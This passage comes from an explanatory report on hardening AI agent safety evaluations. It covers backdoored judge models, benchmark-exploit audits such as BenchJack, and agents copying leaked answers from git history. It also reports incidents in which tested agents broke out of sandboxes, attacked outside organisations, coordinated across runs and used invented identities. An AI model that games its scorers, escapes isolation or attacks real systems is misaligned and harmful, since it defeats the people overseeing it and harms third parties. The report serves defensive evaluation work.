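The most detailed experiments on poisoned evaluators concern backdoored judges. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BadJudge*, trained a judge to score answers from 1 to 5 and poisoned 10% of its training examples. They also trained a second model, the one under test, to put a trigger into every answer. The effect depended on how much of the judge's training data the attacker controlled. With a rare word as the trigger, the results were:

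| What the attacker controls | How this might happen | Average score before | Average score after | Top marks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text of some examples | Planting text on websites that developers will collect | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1% |
| The text and its score | Working as an annotator | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25% |
| Text, score and choice of examples | Publishing a ready-made judge | 1.51 | 4.90 | 94% |

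Planted web text was a weak method, and subtler triggers based on style or sentence structure gave no increase at that level of access. But Tong and colleagues found that an attacker with full control could poison only 1% of the examples and still get the top mark from the judge 81% of the time.

Their test of a guard model is more relevant to a safety gate. A guard model labels text as safe or unsafe, much as a judge would label the mail agent's replies. After the researchers poisoned 10% of its training data, the model labeled 83% of unsafe prompts in the attack test as safe, up from 45%. Its accuracy on ordinary text stayed at 92.7%, so a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the problem.

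These models were small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and scored short texts. Nobody has shown that the same attack works on a large commercial judge reading long agent transcripts. The attack also needs a trigger in the agent's output. The mail agent's standard sign-off could serve as one, but somebody would have to arrange both the sign-off and the judge's training. A company that downloads a free judge from the same supplier as its agent model would give that supplier the opportunity to do both.

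Tong and colleagues found that they could easily counter their own attack by averaging the weights of two judges trained from the same base model for different kinds of scoring. The merged judge gave no top marks to answers containing the trigger, even though both original judges had the backdoor. A company that rents its judge from a provider cannot do this because it has no access to the weights.

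### Decay and leftovers from earlier runs

Decay is probably a more common problem than tampering, since it happens without anyone altering the data. Anthropic points out that the correct answers for research agents change as the material they consult changes. An agent that gives last year's correct answer may then score higher than one that reports the current facts.

Mock services go stale in a similar way. Suppose the company adds payment details to its real customer database but doesn't update the mock. The mail agent can then leak only names and addresses in the tests, while the released version can also leak card numbers. A harness may also store verdicts and reuse them to avoid paying a judge twice for the same work. If it files them by case number alone, a new version of the agent will receive the old version's verdicts.

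A harness can read the wrong file even when the test data hasn't changed. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (2026) examines a benchmark for tracing faults in large software systems. Some of its cases come with two data tables. The documentation matched one table, but the released program read the other. On one group of cases, the same method scored 0.960 with the first table and 0.576 with the second, and neither run produced an error message.

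Changes left over from earlier runs can also affect later ones. Anthropic lists leftover files, cached data and exhausted computing resources among the causes of misleading results. If the mail agent moves a planted message to the spam folder in one run and the harness does not restore the mailbox, the agent may never find the message in the next run. The agent might also save a note in its memory that a certain address looks suspicious. That note would help it in every later run, although the released agent would start without it.

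### Controls on the fixtures

The easiest control is a *record of origin* for each fixture, showing who made it, from what source, when, and who has changed it since. Each evaluation result should be recorded with the fixture versions used. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) describes benchmark results as "versioned events, not timeless labels" and recommends explicit links between versions after a repair. For the mail agent, this could mean running the previous release on the corrected cases as well, so that engineers can tell whether a result changed because of the agent or the test. But a record of origin is reliable only if the people who fill it in are honest, and even a trustworthy source can supply faulty data.

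The team can then freeze the fixtures and store a list with a *hash* of each file, a short code that will almost certainly differ if anyone changes even one character. The harness recomputes the hashes before every evaluation and stops if one does not match the list. The list has to cover the judge's instructions and examples as well as the test cases. It also has to be stored where people who can edit the fixtures cannot access it, or they could change a file and update its hash to match.

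A hash cannot reveal faults that were in the data before the team froze them. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to audit 3,900 safety and alignment tasks and flagged major faults in 42.2% of them, with no suggestion of tampering. Some of the model's findings were wrong, but even half that share would be a lot of faulty tests to freeze. Hashing also cannot detect stale data, because an outdated mock still matches its hash, so the team needs to compare mocks with the live services regularly. The team cannot hash a rented judge model, so the provider could change it without the harness detecting the change.

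*Separate write permission* means the people who build the agent or are responsible for its release date can read the results but cannot edit the fixtures. The agent should have no write access either. CAISI gives the example of SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark whose tasks typically restore the test files before scoring in case the agent has changed them. The people who maintain the fixtures can still alter them at will.

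The usual safeguard is a *two-person rule*, under which a second person must approve every change. It stops an insider from tampering with the test data if the second person reads the change and is not colluding. It is less effective at catching honest mistakes. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a scientific data analysis benchmark that its creators and nine outside experts had reviewed over several rounds. In one task, the instructions named one data file and the reference solution used another. In a second, the instructions asked for chemical formulas in a standard notation, but the scorer looked for drug names. The benchmark's creators confirmed all 12 defects. Each file looked reasonable by itself, so a reviewer who checks one change at a time could easily miss either fault.

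A *clean environment* for each run prevents one run from affecting the next. The harness builds a new mailbox, database and agent memory from the frozen copies, and destroys all three after the run. CAISI also recommends removing version histories and other files that could reveal solutions. But rebuilding the environment reproduces any fault in the frozen copies and does not reset anything stored elsewhere, such as a cache of verdicts. It also cannot undo changes to the agent itself, as the self-modifying agents in Roesner and Kohno's experiment show.

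*Canary cases* are test cases whose correct verdicts the team already knows. Anthropic recommends a reference solution for every task, a working answer that should pass, to prove that the task is solvable and the scorer is set up correctly. A safety gate has a greater need for cases that should fail. For the mail agent, engineers could store ten transcripts with obvious leaks and ten harmless ones, mix them into every evaluation, and stop the evaluation if the verdict on any of them is wrong. This would reveal a broken scorer, mixed-up saved verdicts or a judge that has suddenly become lenient, but not altered labels on other cases.

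Ordinary canaries would also miss a backdoored judge, because they do not contain the trigger. The poisoned guard model in *BadJudge* would have passed such a test about as well as the clean one. To improve the canaries, evaluators could make them by inserting a leak into each of the agent's own recent transcripts. These canaries will contain the trigger if the agent puts it into every message, but not if the agent uses it only when it leaks data.

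### Relabelling a random sample

The last control is *blind relabelling*. Someone from outside the team reads a random sample of cases without seeing the existing labels and records which outcomes should count as unsafe. The team then compares the two sets of labels. Someone who cannot edit the fixtures should draw the sample after they are frozen, so that nobody can restore the right labels before the check.

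Suppose 10 of the mail agent's 200 labels have been altered and the outsider relabels 30 cases. The chance that the sample contains none of the altered ones is

(170 / 200) × (169 / 199) × … × (161 / 191) ≈ 19%.

Each of the ten factors is the chance that one more altered case is among the 170 the outsider does not read. The check therefore finds at least one altered label 81% of the time. To reach 95%, the outsider would have to read 51 cases.

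Someone who wants the agent to pass faces a trade-off, because each further alteration helps the agent but also makes discovery more likely:

| Altered labels, all on risky cases | Agent passes the gate | Sample of 30 finds at least one | Agent passes and sample finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 56% | 3% |
| 10 | 38% | 81% | 7% |
| 15 | 97% | 92% | 8% |

The tamperer does best by altering 13 labels, in which case the agent passes and the tampering goes undetected about 9% of the time. Without the check, altering 16 labels would guarantee a pass, because only four cases could then produce an unsafe verdict.

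These figures assume that the outsider never makes a mistake and that the team holds the agent whenever the labels disagree. An outsider who misjudges 2% of cases would disagree with at least one of 30 correct labels 45% of the time. Other disagreements will expose honest errors in the labels. Tu and colleagues report that when experts reviewed 50 tasks from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, they revised the question, the answer or both in 17 of them. When labels disagree, the team should therefore check the record of changes before accusing anyone of tampering.

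Anthropic's test of a good task is whether two experts would independently reach the same verdict. If a second outsider agrees with the first, the stored label is probably wrong, and if the two disagree, the case itself is probably unclear. Relabelling doesn't check the mock services or the judge's examples unless the outsider reads those too. CAISI advises evaluators to store labels from human review for reuse. Once stored, those labels are fixtures that need the same protection as the rest.

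## Separating the agent from its scorer

Frozen fixtures and restricted permissions protect the test data until a run starts. During the run, the agent can change many of the files and records that the harness will later inspect. The scorer should therefore check anything the agent can write before using it to decide the score.

A breach of this principle can cause a false pass even if the agent has no intention of cheating. Suppose the mail agent keeps its mailbox tidy by deleting half of its sent messages at random, and the scorer looks for leaks in the outbox. Half of the leaks will have gone by the time the scorer looks. In each of the 20 risky cases, the chance of a recorded leak falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and

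P(X ≤ 4) = 0.003 + 0.021 + 0.067 + 0.134 + 0.190 ≈ 41%.

With a faultless harness, the same agent passed 0.6% of the time.

### Drawing the trust boundary

A *trust boundary* separates what the agent can affect from what the scorer can rely on. The agent's side includes the model, the scaffold and everything the agent can write to, such as its working files, mailbox and messages in the transcript. The scorer's side includes the labels, reference answers, scoring code, judge's instructions and combined results.

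Both the agent and the scorer use the environment. The mock mail server has to accept messages from the agent, but it can also keep a delivery log that the agent cannot edit. A scorer that reads this log will find the leaks even though the mail agent deleted those messages from its outbox.

The scorer still has to read the agent's reply to the customer, because that reply is part of what it scores. It should treat the reply only as text to examine, never as a verdict or an instruction.

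To find gaps in the boundary, engineers can list everything the scorer reads and ask what would happen if the agent controlled each item. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes this question in its Agent-Eval Checklist, which has 30 checks for people who build agent benchmarks.

### Eight classes of flaw

The checklist grew out of a review of reported cases in which agents had gained a score without doing the task. Wang and colleagues, who work at the University of California, Berkeley, sorted the causes into eight classes. This table applies them to the mail agent, with repairs based on the checklist:

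| Flaw | How it might look in the mail agent's harness | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Shared environment | The scorer runs on the machine where the agent has just been working | Copy the agent's output to a separate machine and score it there |
| Reachable answers | The agent can open the folder that holds the labels | Keep labels and reference answers out of the agent's environment |
| Agent input executed by the evaluator | The scorer runs part of a reply as program code | Read replies only as data and reject any in the wrong format |
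| Instructions aimed at the judge | A reply includes a sentence telling the judge to mark it safe | Mark off the agent's text clearly and compare the verdict with a rule-based check |
| Weak string matching | A reply counts as correct if the right balance appears anywhere, even in a list of every customer's balance | Require a close match and test the matcher on replies it should reject |
| Gaps in scoring logic | The scorer crashes and the harness records a safe run | Make sure every case goes through the whole scoring process, and run a null agent on each |
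| Trusted untrusted output | The harness takes the verdict from a file the agent could have written | Compute the verdict from records the agent cannot change |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has administrator rights that it never needs | Grant only the access each case requires |

SWE-bench Verified runs its tests in the same environment as the agent's code, and Wang and colleagues found that the harness restores only the test files on its list. An agent can add a new file that changes the results the test program reports, and the harness then accepts those results. Starting with a clean copy of everything and bringing in only the agent's work is safer, because nobody has to predict which files an agent might add. *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* describes a simpler fault in SWE-Lancer, another software benchmark, where the agent could overwrite the test files.

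An agent may be able to get the answers even if it and the scorer run on separate machines. NetArena, a benchmark on managing computer networks, published 5,000 questions and answers from one of its parts in a public code repository. A sandbox can't make those answers secret again, so the designers would have to write new questions or generate new ones for each evaluation.

Gaps in the scoring logic are harder to recognise because each part of the code may work as intended. *Fake Scores, Real Consequences*, which the Berkeley team posted in April 2026, describes a task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that requires the agent to write a fast calculation in C. One test checks that the C program exists and the others check that the answers are correct and fast, but no test checks that the answers come from the C program. In MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning work, an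 error inside the scorer produced an empty score that later steps did not treat as a failure.

Excessive permissions rarely corrupt a score by themselves, but they make other flaws more serious. If the scorer runs the agent's text as code, for example, administrator rights could let the agent take over the whole machine as well as change its score. The number of flaws in each class is approximate because the classes overlap. Wang and colleagues classify the SWE-bench Verified flaw as a shared environment in one part of their paper and as trusted output in another.

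### What BenchJack found

BenchJack is a program that Wang and colleagues built to look for these flaws automatically. It directs a coding agent, in this study Claude Code, through three stages:

1. The coding agent maps the benchmark, noting how an evaluation starts, where the scoring code is and where the tested agent's output enters it.
2. It compares the design with the eight classes and records each flaw, how serious it is and which tasks it affects.
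3. It writes an exploit, runs it, and keeps improving it to get the highest score it can without doing the tasks.

The exploit must start the benchmark in the official way, with a standard or minimal agent. It can use only the information and actions available to a model during a real evaluation. Wang and colleagues chose the score as the target because a score is easier to confirm than a suspected flaw.

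BenchJack reported 219 flaws across ten benchmarks of software work, web browsing, desktop use and similar tasks, and produced a working exploit for each benchmark. On nine of them, the exploit achieved a near-perfect score without solving a single task. The exception was AgentBench, a collection of different kinds of task, where the exploit succeeded on all the database tasks but on fewer than 90% of the tasks overall.

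The exploits confirm that the flaws they use are real, but many of the 219 flaws are minor or affect only one task. Most of the others affect every task in a benchmark, and these caused nearly all the damage. The successful exploits most often relied on the agent and scorer sharing an environment or on the scorer trusting the agent's output, and each of these flaws appeared in four of the ten benchmarks. A team with little time should therefore check where the scorer runs and who can write to its inputs before inspecting individual cases.

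The team's earlier audits had similar results. *Fake Scores, Real Consequences* reports 45 confirmed exploits across 13 benchmarks. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes a separate audit in which an exploit agent scored 100% on five of eight benchmarks and about 100% on a sixth. It scored about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests desktop use. BenchJack later exceeded 90% on OSWorld, so the audit Buntz describes had probably missed some ways to exploit it. When an audit finds few exploits, the reason may be the auditor's limits more than the harness's security.

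### Why some benchmarks could be repaired

Wang and colleagues also had a coding agent patch each benchmark after BenchJack had broken it. Almost all the original exploits then stopped working. But when BenchJack searched again, it found new ones, and the patches had cut the number of exploitable tasks by more than half in only four of the ten benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable.

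The team continued with the four benchmarks that had improved: AgentBench, OSWorld, SWE-bench Pro and WebArena, which tests web browsing. In each round, BenchJack attacked the latest version of each benchmark, and the coding agent patched the flaws BenchJack had exploited. After three rounds, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen from nearly 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena.

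According to Wang and colleagues, these benchmarks were better designed from the start. They kept the agent's environment well separated, scored the same output the same way every time, and read the agent's output in a fixed format. A flaw in such a design tends to be a local mistake that a patch can correct. If the agent's code runs in the same process as the scorer, the agent can look for another way to change the score after a patch blocks the first, so the only solution is to move the scorer out of the agent's reach.

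This explanation is plausible, but it fits SWE-bench Pro less well than the other three benchmarks, because the paper lists a shared environment among SWE-bench Pro's main flaws. The team selected the four benchmarks because their first patches had held, so the success rate is weak evidence of how many benchmarks can be repaired this way. Zero exploitable tasks means only that BenchJack found no further exploit. Claude Code wrote both the exploits and the patches, so a kind of attack it tends to overlook could have survived all three rounds.

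### Do ordinary agents use these flaws?

BenchJack can read the whole benchmark and explicitly aims to score without doing the work, whereas an ordinary agent has a task to complete and often cannot see the scoring code. A near-perfect score from an exploit therefore shows that an agent could cheat, but doesn't measure how often agents do. CAISI's lower bounds for successful cheating are far below BenchJack's scores.

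The best reply to this objection is that ordinary agents have used some of the same flaws without anyone telling them to. SWE-bench takes its tasks from bugs that developers have already fixed in public software. OpenAI explains that the model receives a description of the bug and the code from before the fix, but does not see the tests. However, some copies of the code came with their git history, a record of changes that included the later fix. An agent that searched this history could find the developers' solution and copy it.

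IQuest-Coder-V1's developers claimed a score of 81.4%. *Fake Scores, Real Consequences* reports that researchers found the model had searched the history for the answer in 24.4% of its runs, and that the corrected score was 76.2%. If all of those runs had succeeded and the correction had counted them all as failures, the score would have dropped to 57%. The actual drop was much smaller, which suggests that the model could have solved most of these tasks without the leak. The share of runs that use a leak can therefore be very different from the leak's effect on the score.

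Outsiders could investigate the leak because the SWE-bench repository publishes logs of submitted runs. CAISI recommends that other evaluators share transcripts too, or at least describe their settings and how they looked for cheating. Few companies are likely to publish transcripts from an internal release evaluation, so their own staff or an outside auditor would have to review them.

Removing the leak also proved difficult. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from the coding company Poolside, reports the same fault in Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench, after others had reported it in SWE-bench Pro. In SWE-PolyBench, the published ready-made environments had been repaired, but not the code for building new ones. SWE-bench Multilingual removed other branches of the history but left some labels that could still lead to the solution.

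Agents can also find the same fix on the internet. The software company Cursor examined runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and found that the model took solutions from the public web much more often than from the local history. Even the installed software can hint that a solution exists, as it did in one task where engineers had built the environment after the bug was fixed.

These cases show that agents find and use leaked answers. They are weaker evidence that agents will attack a scorer directly, which usually takes more steps. But a person who wants an agent to pass can study the harness as thoroughly as BenchJack does, and needs only one working exploit.

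These audits covered only capability benchmarks, but the same flaws could let an agent change its verdict from unsafe to safe in a safety-behaviour test, or lower its own score in a dangerous-capability test. The mail agent has little reason to attack its scorer if it can complete its task without doing so. Its engineers should worry first about accidents such as the deleted messages, then about someone deliberately exploiting the harness.

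### When tested agents reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents under test had attacked outside organisations or people. The incidents show how isolation can fail, but they are not evidence of how released agents behave, because all three were testing hacking skills with some of the usual safeguards off.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an evaluation on ExploitGym, where agents have to exploit faulty software to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI had cut off the agents' internet access but let them install software from a package service on its own network. Many runs shared this service, which could itself reach the internet. The agents exploited unknown flaws in the service to get online and left messages for one another. Some then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models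 and datasets, while looking for solutions. Because the runs had shared their discoveries, a calculation that assumes independent runs, like the one for the mail agent's gate, would not be valid for them.

The attack did not raise the agents' scores. Most agents had already obtained the hidden string by cheating, but they had read online that the scorer also checked whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check. A gate based only on scores would therefore have missed the most serious conduct in the evaluation.

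The difficulty of the tasks contributed to the problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. If a task has no honest solution, an agent that keeps trying can pass only by cheating. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task appears broken.

In a later test, OpenAI found that the production scaffold and system prompt could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

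Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which models broke into the systems of three organisations without a technical escape. The prompt told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation partner had left the connection open. One fictional target had the same name as a real company's website, and the model attacked the real company.

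Anthropic discovered the incidents only when it reviewed 141,006 earlier runs after OpenAI's disclosure. The oldest were about three months old by then. Anthropic believes it could have found the problem sooner by checking every route to the internet in advance and monitoring the runs live. It regards the incidents as closer to a harness and operational failure than an alignment failure, although one model carried on after recognising that its target was real.

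AISI, by contrast, gave the models internet access to measure what they could do with the resources of a human attacker. Across 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks, AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press for its approval, but a human reviewer rejected it. The sandbox kept the agents out of AISI's other systems, but it was not set up to protect anyone else.

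AISI's runs were not fully independent either. One agent left public messages offering help to others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had created. AISI has since decided that staff must justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

### A procedure for isolating the mail agent

The harness for the mail agent could separate the agent from its scorer in six steps:

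1. The harness leaves the labels, the reference answers, the scoring code and any history that contains them out of the clean environment it builds for each run. No two runs share a mail server or any other service through which agents could exchange messages.
2. The harness blocks all network access except to the addresses on a short list. It then tries to reach a blocked address from inside the environment and stops the evaluation if the attempt succeeds.
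3. During the run, a monitor outside the environment records deliveries and network traffic. It stops the run if the agent tries to get past the limits, and the team treats the attempt as a safety finding even if the score is good.
4. When the run ends, the harness stops every process that the agent started. It copies out the agent's replies and the server's delivery log, and leaves everything else behind.
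5. The scorer starts in a fresh environment with clean copies of its files and checks their hashes. It then confirms that each reply has the expected format. If a reply does not, the run is invalid, and the gate counts it both ways.
6. The scorer applies some checks that the agent has never been able to read. For example, it searches every outgoing message for customer data, including messages to addresses that the test case does not mention.

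CAISI suggests similar hidden checks for coding tasks. If the hidden tests use different values from the visible ones, a program that only stores the expected answers will fail them. But the hidden tests have to check the same requirements, or legitimate solutions will fail too.

The agent's instructions should also describe the limits truthfully. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had stated clearly which systems were in scope. CAISI has rewritten several of its prompts after finding rules that were missing, ambiguous or too broad. One rule for a hacking benchmark had forbidden models to look up any additional details about a flaw, although a human researcher would normally download and study the software's source code. The new rule allows this but still forbids looking up detailed analyses or ready-made attacks. A clear rule makes violations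 easier to identify, but an agent can still break it, so the network limits must work even if the agent ignores the rule.

### The cost in realism

Each barrier makes the test less like real use. CAISI found that models in its evaluations used the internet most often to install software, and that some consulted documentation. A model that cannot do either may score below its real ability, which could contribute to a false pass in a dangerous-capability test. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations entirely offline, but its cyber evaluations allow software installation and access to selected websites.

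OpenAI's incident shows that an agent can escape even through a service for installing software. Giving each run a read-only copy of the necessary packages would be safer, but the copy takes more work to maintain and will lack any package nobody expected the agent to need.

Sometimes a narrower restriction is enough. Deleting a project's whole git history would prevent the SWE-bench leak, but the software vendor Superconductor removes only the history after the task's starting point. Agents can still record their own changes, as in a real project, and read the older history, which programmers often consult to understand why the code looks as it does.

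The mail agent may have to open links that customers send. If every link fails in the test environment, the agent cannot do part of its job, and the model has a strong hint that the messages are artificial. The team can restore much of the realism without opening the network by putting copies of the linked pages in the environment. These copies will not change between visits or react to what the agent enters, as live sites can. If the released agent will have access to such live sites, the team should list them among the hazards the suite does not test.

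## Checking the judge against human labels

Keeping the agent away from its scorer stops it from changing the verdict, but the scorer can still be wrong, whether it is a coded rule, a judge, a human reviewer or a combination of these. The mail agent's engineers need to know how many leaks their scorer misses.

### What rules, judges and people can see

| Scorer | What it examines | What it tends to miss |
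|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | The delivery log and the final state of the database | Leaks in a form that the rule's author did not foresee, and attempts that failed |
| Judge | The transcript and any other records the harness supplies | Small unsafe details in a long run, and unsafe acts that the agent never mentions |
| Human reviewer | The same records, with knowledge of the company's policies | Details that a tired reader skips, and runs that nobody has time to read |

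*OpenAgentSafety* used GPT-4.1 as a judge alongside the rule-based script. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that the judge rated a run safe when the script had found an unsafe change, such as a leaked document, in 5.7% of tasks for GPT-4o and 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. The other five models fell in between. Many of these disagreements involved credentials or security settings, where the judge missed a small but harmful action.

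Overall rates can hide such errors. For Claude Sonnet 4, the judge and the script both reported an unsafe rate of 49.06%, so the number of runs flagged only by the judge must equal the number flagged only by the script. A team that compared only these rates would have concluded that the two methods agreed perfectly.

Two experts labeled the 100 runs in the GPT-4o sample and agreed with each other 94% of the time. They considered 71.7% of the runs unsafe, while the judge flagged only 35.9%. Even if every run the judge flagged was unsafe, it caught only half of the unsafe runs. It often missed runs where the agent called tools to carry out an unsafe request without ever saying that it would comply.

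These misses don't all affect a gate equally. Among the runs the experts thought had reached the hazard, the judge labelled 27.4% as early failures and another 27.4% as safe, whereas the experts labelled only 9.6% as safe. A gate that counts invalid runs both ways may hold the agent because of the supposed failures, but nothing flags a run mislabelled as safe.

A newer judge than GPT-4.1 has shown a similar weakness. *Claw-Eval* (2026) compares Gemini 3 Flash with a scoring system that combines rules and a judge. The researchers gave Gemini the full transcript of each run, including every tool call, and the scorer's source code. It still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the combined system had found. When they added the server's logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. Gemini could read the rules but did not apply them reliably, and it sometimes explained away what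 the agent had done. With only 27 violations, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 63%. The comparison also doesn't cover violations that the rules overlooked.

A judge does much worse if it sees only the end of a run. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. Four kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and this reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the kind, but it would have flagged the correct runs equally often, so it could not have detected any of the faults. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 correct runs.

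*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with agents that use health records. The researchers inserted errors into 416 verified runs and tested six judges. When the judges saw only the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not identify errors that left the answer unchanged. They did considerably better when they saw the records system's actual responses. Combined with a rule-based checker that could consult the full record, they detected 97% of the inserted errors. But rules can also check the wrong thing. The benchmark's original scorer accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check.

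It makes sense to use rules for whatever a program can verify and a judge for the rest. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses rules to check tool arguments, results and changes to the environment, and a judge for violations that depend on the meaning of a request or action. The judge's input leaves out which experimental condition a run belongs to. For the mail agent, a rule can search outgoing messages for account numbers, while a judge assesses whether a vaguely worded reply reveals that someone is a customer. The judge's input should leave out whether the run comes from the current release or the one awaiting approval.

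Some disagreements between judges and human annotators are about standards rather than facts. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the judge's verdicts largely matched those of human annotators, and the differences usually came from how each interpreted the criteria. In one case, the judge decided that an agent had handled sensitive data safely because it had never opened the items that contained it. A team that measures reach rates would instead count that run as untested.

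Clear criteria can make a judge much more reliable. Ding and colleagues gave GPT-4o a note for each of 250 desktop tasks, listing the actions that would count as harmful, and compared its verdicts with independent human labels for all of them. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Agreement was high for runs by both Claude 4.5 Sonnet and CoAct-1, a system of several agents, but it was higher for Claude (0.945) than for CoAct-1 (0.864).

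### Which error causes a false pass

A judge's *sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of unsafe runs that it flags. Its *specificity* is the share of safe runs that it does not flag.

A judge with low sensitivity passes many unsafe runs, while low specificity leads it to flag safe ones. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, doesn't measure how many unsafe runs the judge misses. A judge that flags only one blatant leak and misses nine others has 100% precision but 10% sensitivity.

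If a team knows the sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate the true unsafe rate from the rate that the judge reports. The judge's flags come partly from unsafe runs and partly from safe ones:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 to estimate how common something is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty about the judge.

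Suppose every run of the mail agent reaches the planted message, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.98. On average, it flags 6 of the 10 unsafe runs and 3.8 of the 190 safe ones, so the observed rate is 4.9%. This is close to the true rate of 5% because the false alarms nearly offset the four missed leaks. The formula gives (0.049 − 0.02) / 0.58 = 5%. If engineers then rewrote the judge's instructions to eliminate the false alarms but did not improve its sensitivity, the observed rate would drop to 3%, and the agent would look safer even though only the judge had changed.

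### When the correction breaks down

The denominator of the formula, known as Youden's J, is the flag rate on unsafe runs minus the flag rate on safe runs. Mohammadi recommends reporting the same difference for pairs of faulty and correct runs. If J is zero, the judge flags safe and unsafe runs equally often, and no formula can recover the true rate from its flags. If J is small, dividing by it magnifies errors in the other figures.

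The corrected rate can be very uncertain even with a fairly good judge. Suppose the team estimated the judge's sensitivity from 50 runs that humans labeled unsafe and its specificity from 50 they labeled safe. The variance formula that Lee and colleagues use then gives a standard error of about 4.2 percentage points for the mail agent's corrected rate of 5%. The true rate could easily be anywhere from 0 to 13%, so the estimate can't show whether the agent meets a limit of 2%.

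More than half of that variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity, because most runs are safe and even a tiny change in the false-alarm rate affects the total. When flags are rare, people can easily read every flagged run and remove the false alarms. The specificity is then effectively 1, and the team only has to divide the remaining flag rate by the sensitivity. This halves the standard error to about 2.1 points, which is still too large for a firm decision.

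Lee and colleagues show that a judge's error rates can be measured once and reused for every later agent if they depend only on whether an output is truly right or wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that reuse can give badly wrong results when the error rates also depend on who produced the output. On a set of biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 when it judged answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 when it judged answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

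Fiedler's judges marked exam answers, not agents' conduct. But a new version of the mail agent might write longer replies or describe its actions differently, and either change could affect how many leaks the judge detects. Using the old version's figures could then hide a decline in safety.

### The mail agent with two faults

In the second section, only 60% of the mail agent's runs reached the planted message. Now suppose the judge also has a sensitivity of 0.6 and never raises a false alarm. In each of the 20 risky cases, the chance of a flagged leak is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18. The harness expects 3.6 flagged runs, and

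P(X ≤ 4) = 0.019 + 0.083 + 0.173 + 0.228 + 0.213 ≈ 72%.

| Harness | Expected flagged runs | Chance that the agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| Faultless | 10 | 0.6% |
| Reach rate of 60% | 6 | 24% |
| Sensitivity of 0.6 | 6 | 24% |
| Both faults | 3.6 | 72% |

Neither fault alone would get the agent past the gate most of the time, but the two together do. A team can adjust the gate if it knows how many runs reach the message and what share of unsafe runs the judge catches. About 120 runs reach the message, so a limit of 2% allows 2.4 unsafe runs. If the judge catches 60% of unsafe runs, two flags mean an estimated 3.3 unsafe runs, which is over the limit, so the gate can accept no more than one flag. The agent then passes about 10% of the time instead of 72%, but the adjustment cannot replace the evidence lost in unfinished runs and missed leaks.

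The calculation treats the judge's misses as independent, but a judge may miss every leak of a certain kind, such as customer data in an attachment. If all 20 risky cases involve attachments, that judge will flag none of them, and the agent will pass every time.

### Judges under unfamiliar conditions

Developers often validate a judge on one set of outputs and then use it on different ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines how judges perform when the attack, the tested model or the subject changes. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open-weight chat models, using direct requests and four kinds of more elaborate attack. They compared the verdicts of four judges with 6,642 human labels, which rated how far each model had complied on a scale from 1 to 5.

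To compare the judges fairly, the researchers selected 2,746 outputs, half harmful and half harmless within each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. On direct requests, one judge correctly labeled 45% of the outputs from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from Gemma 3 27B. Accuracy also varied with the subject. Changing the score at which a judge calls an output harmful did not solve the problem. On the Llama outputs, a second judge, JailJudge, had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

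Errors like these can make an attack look more effective than it is. One method, best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 altered versions of a request and counts as successful if the judge labels any response harmful. With so many attempts, even an occasional false alarm can produce a false success. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks before the researchers corrected for precision, and the lowest afterwards.

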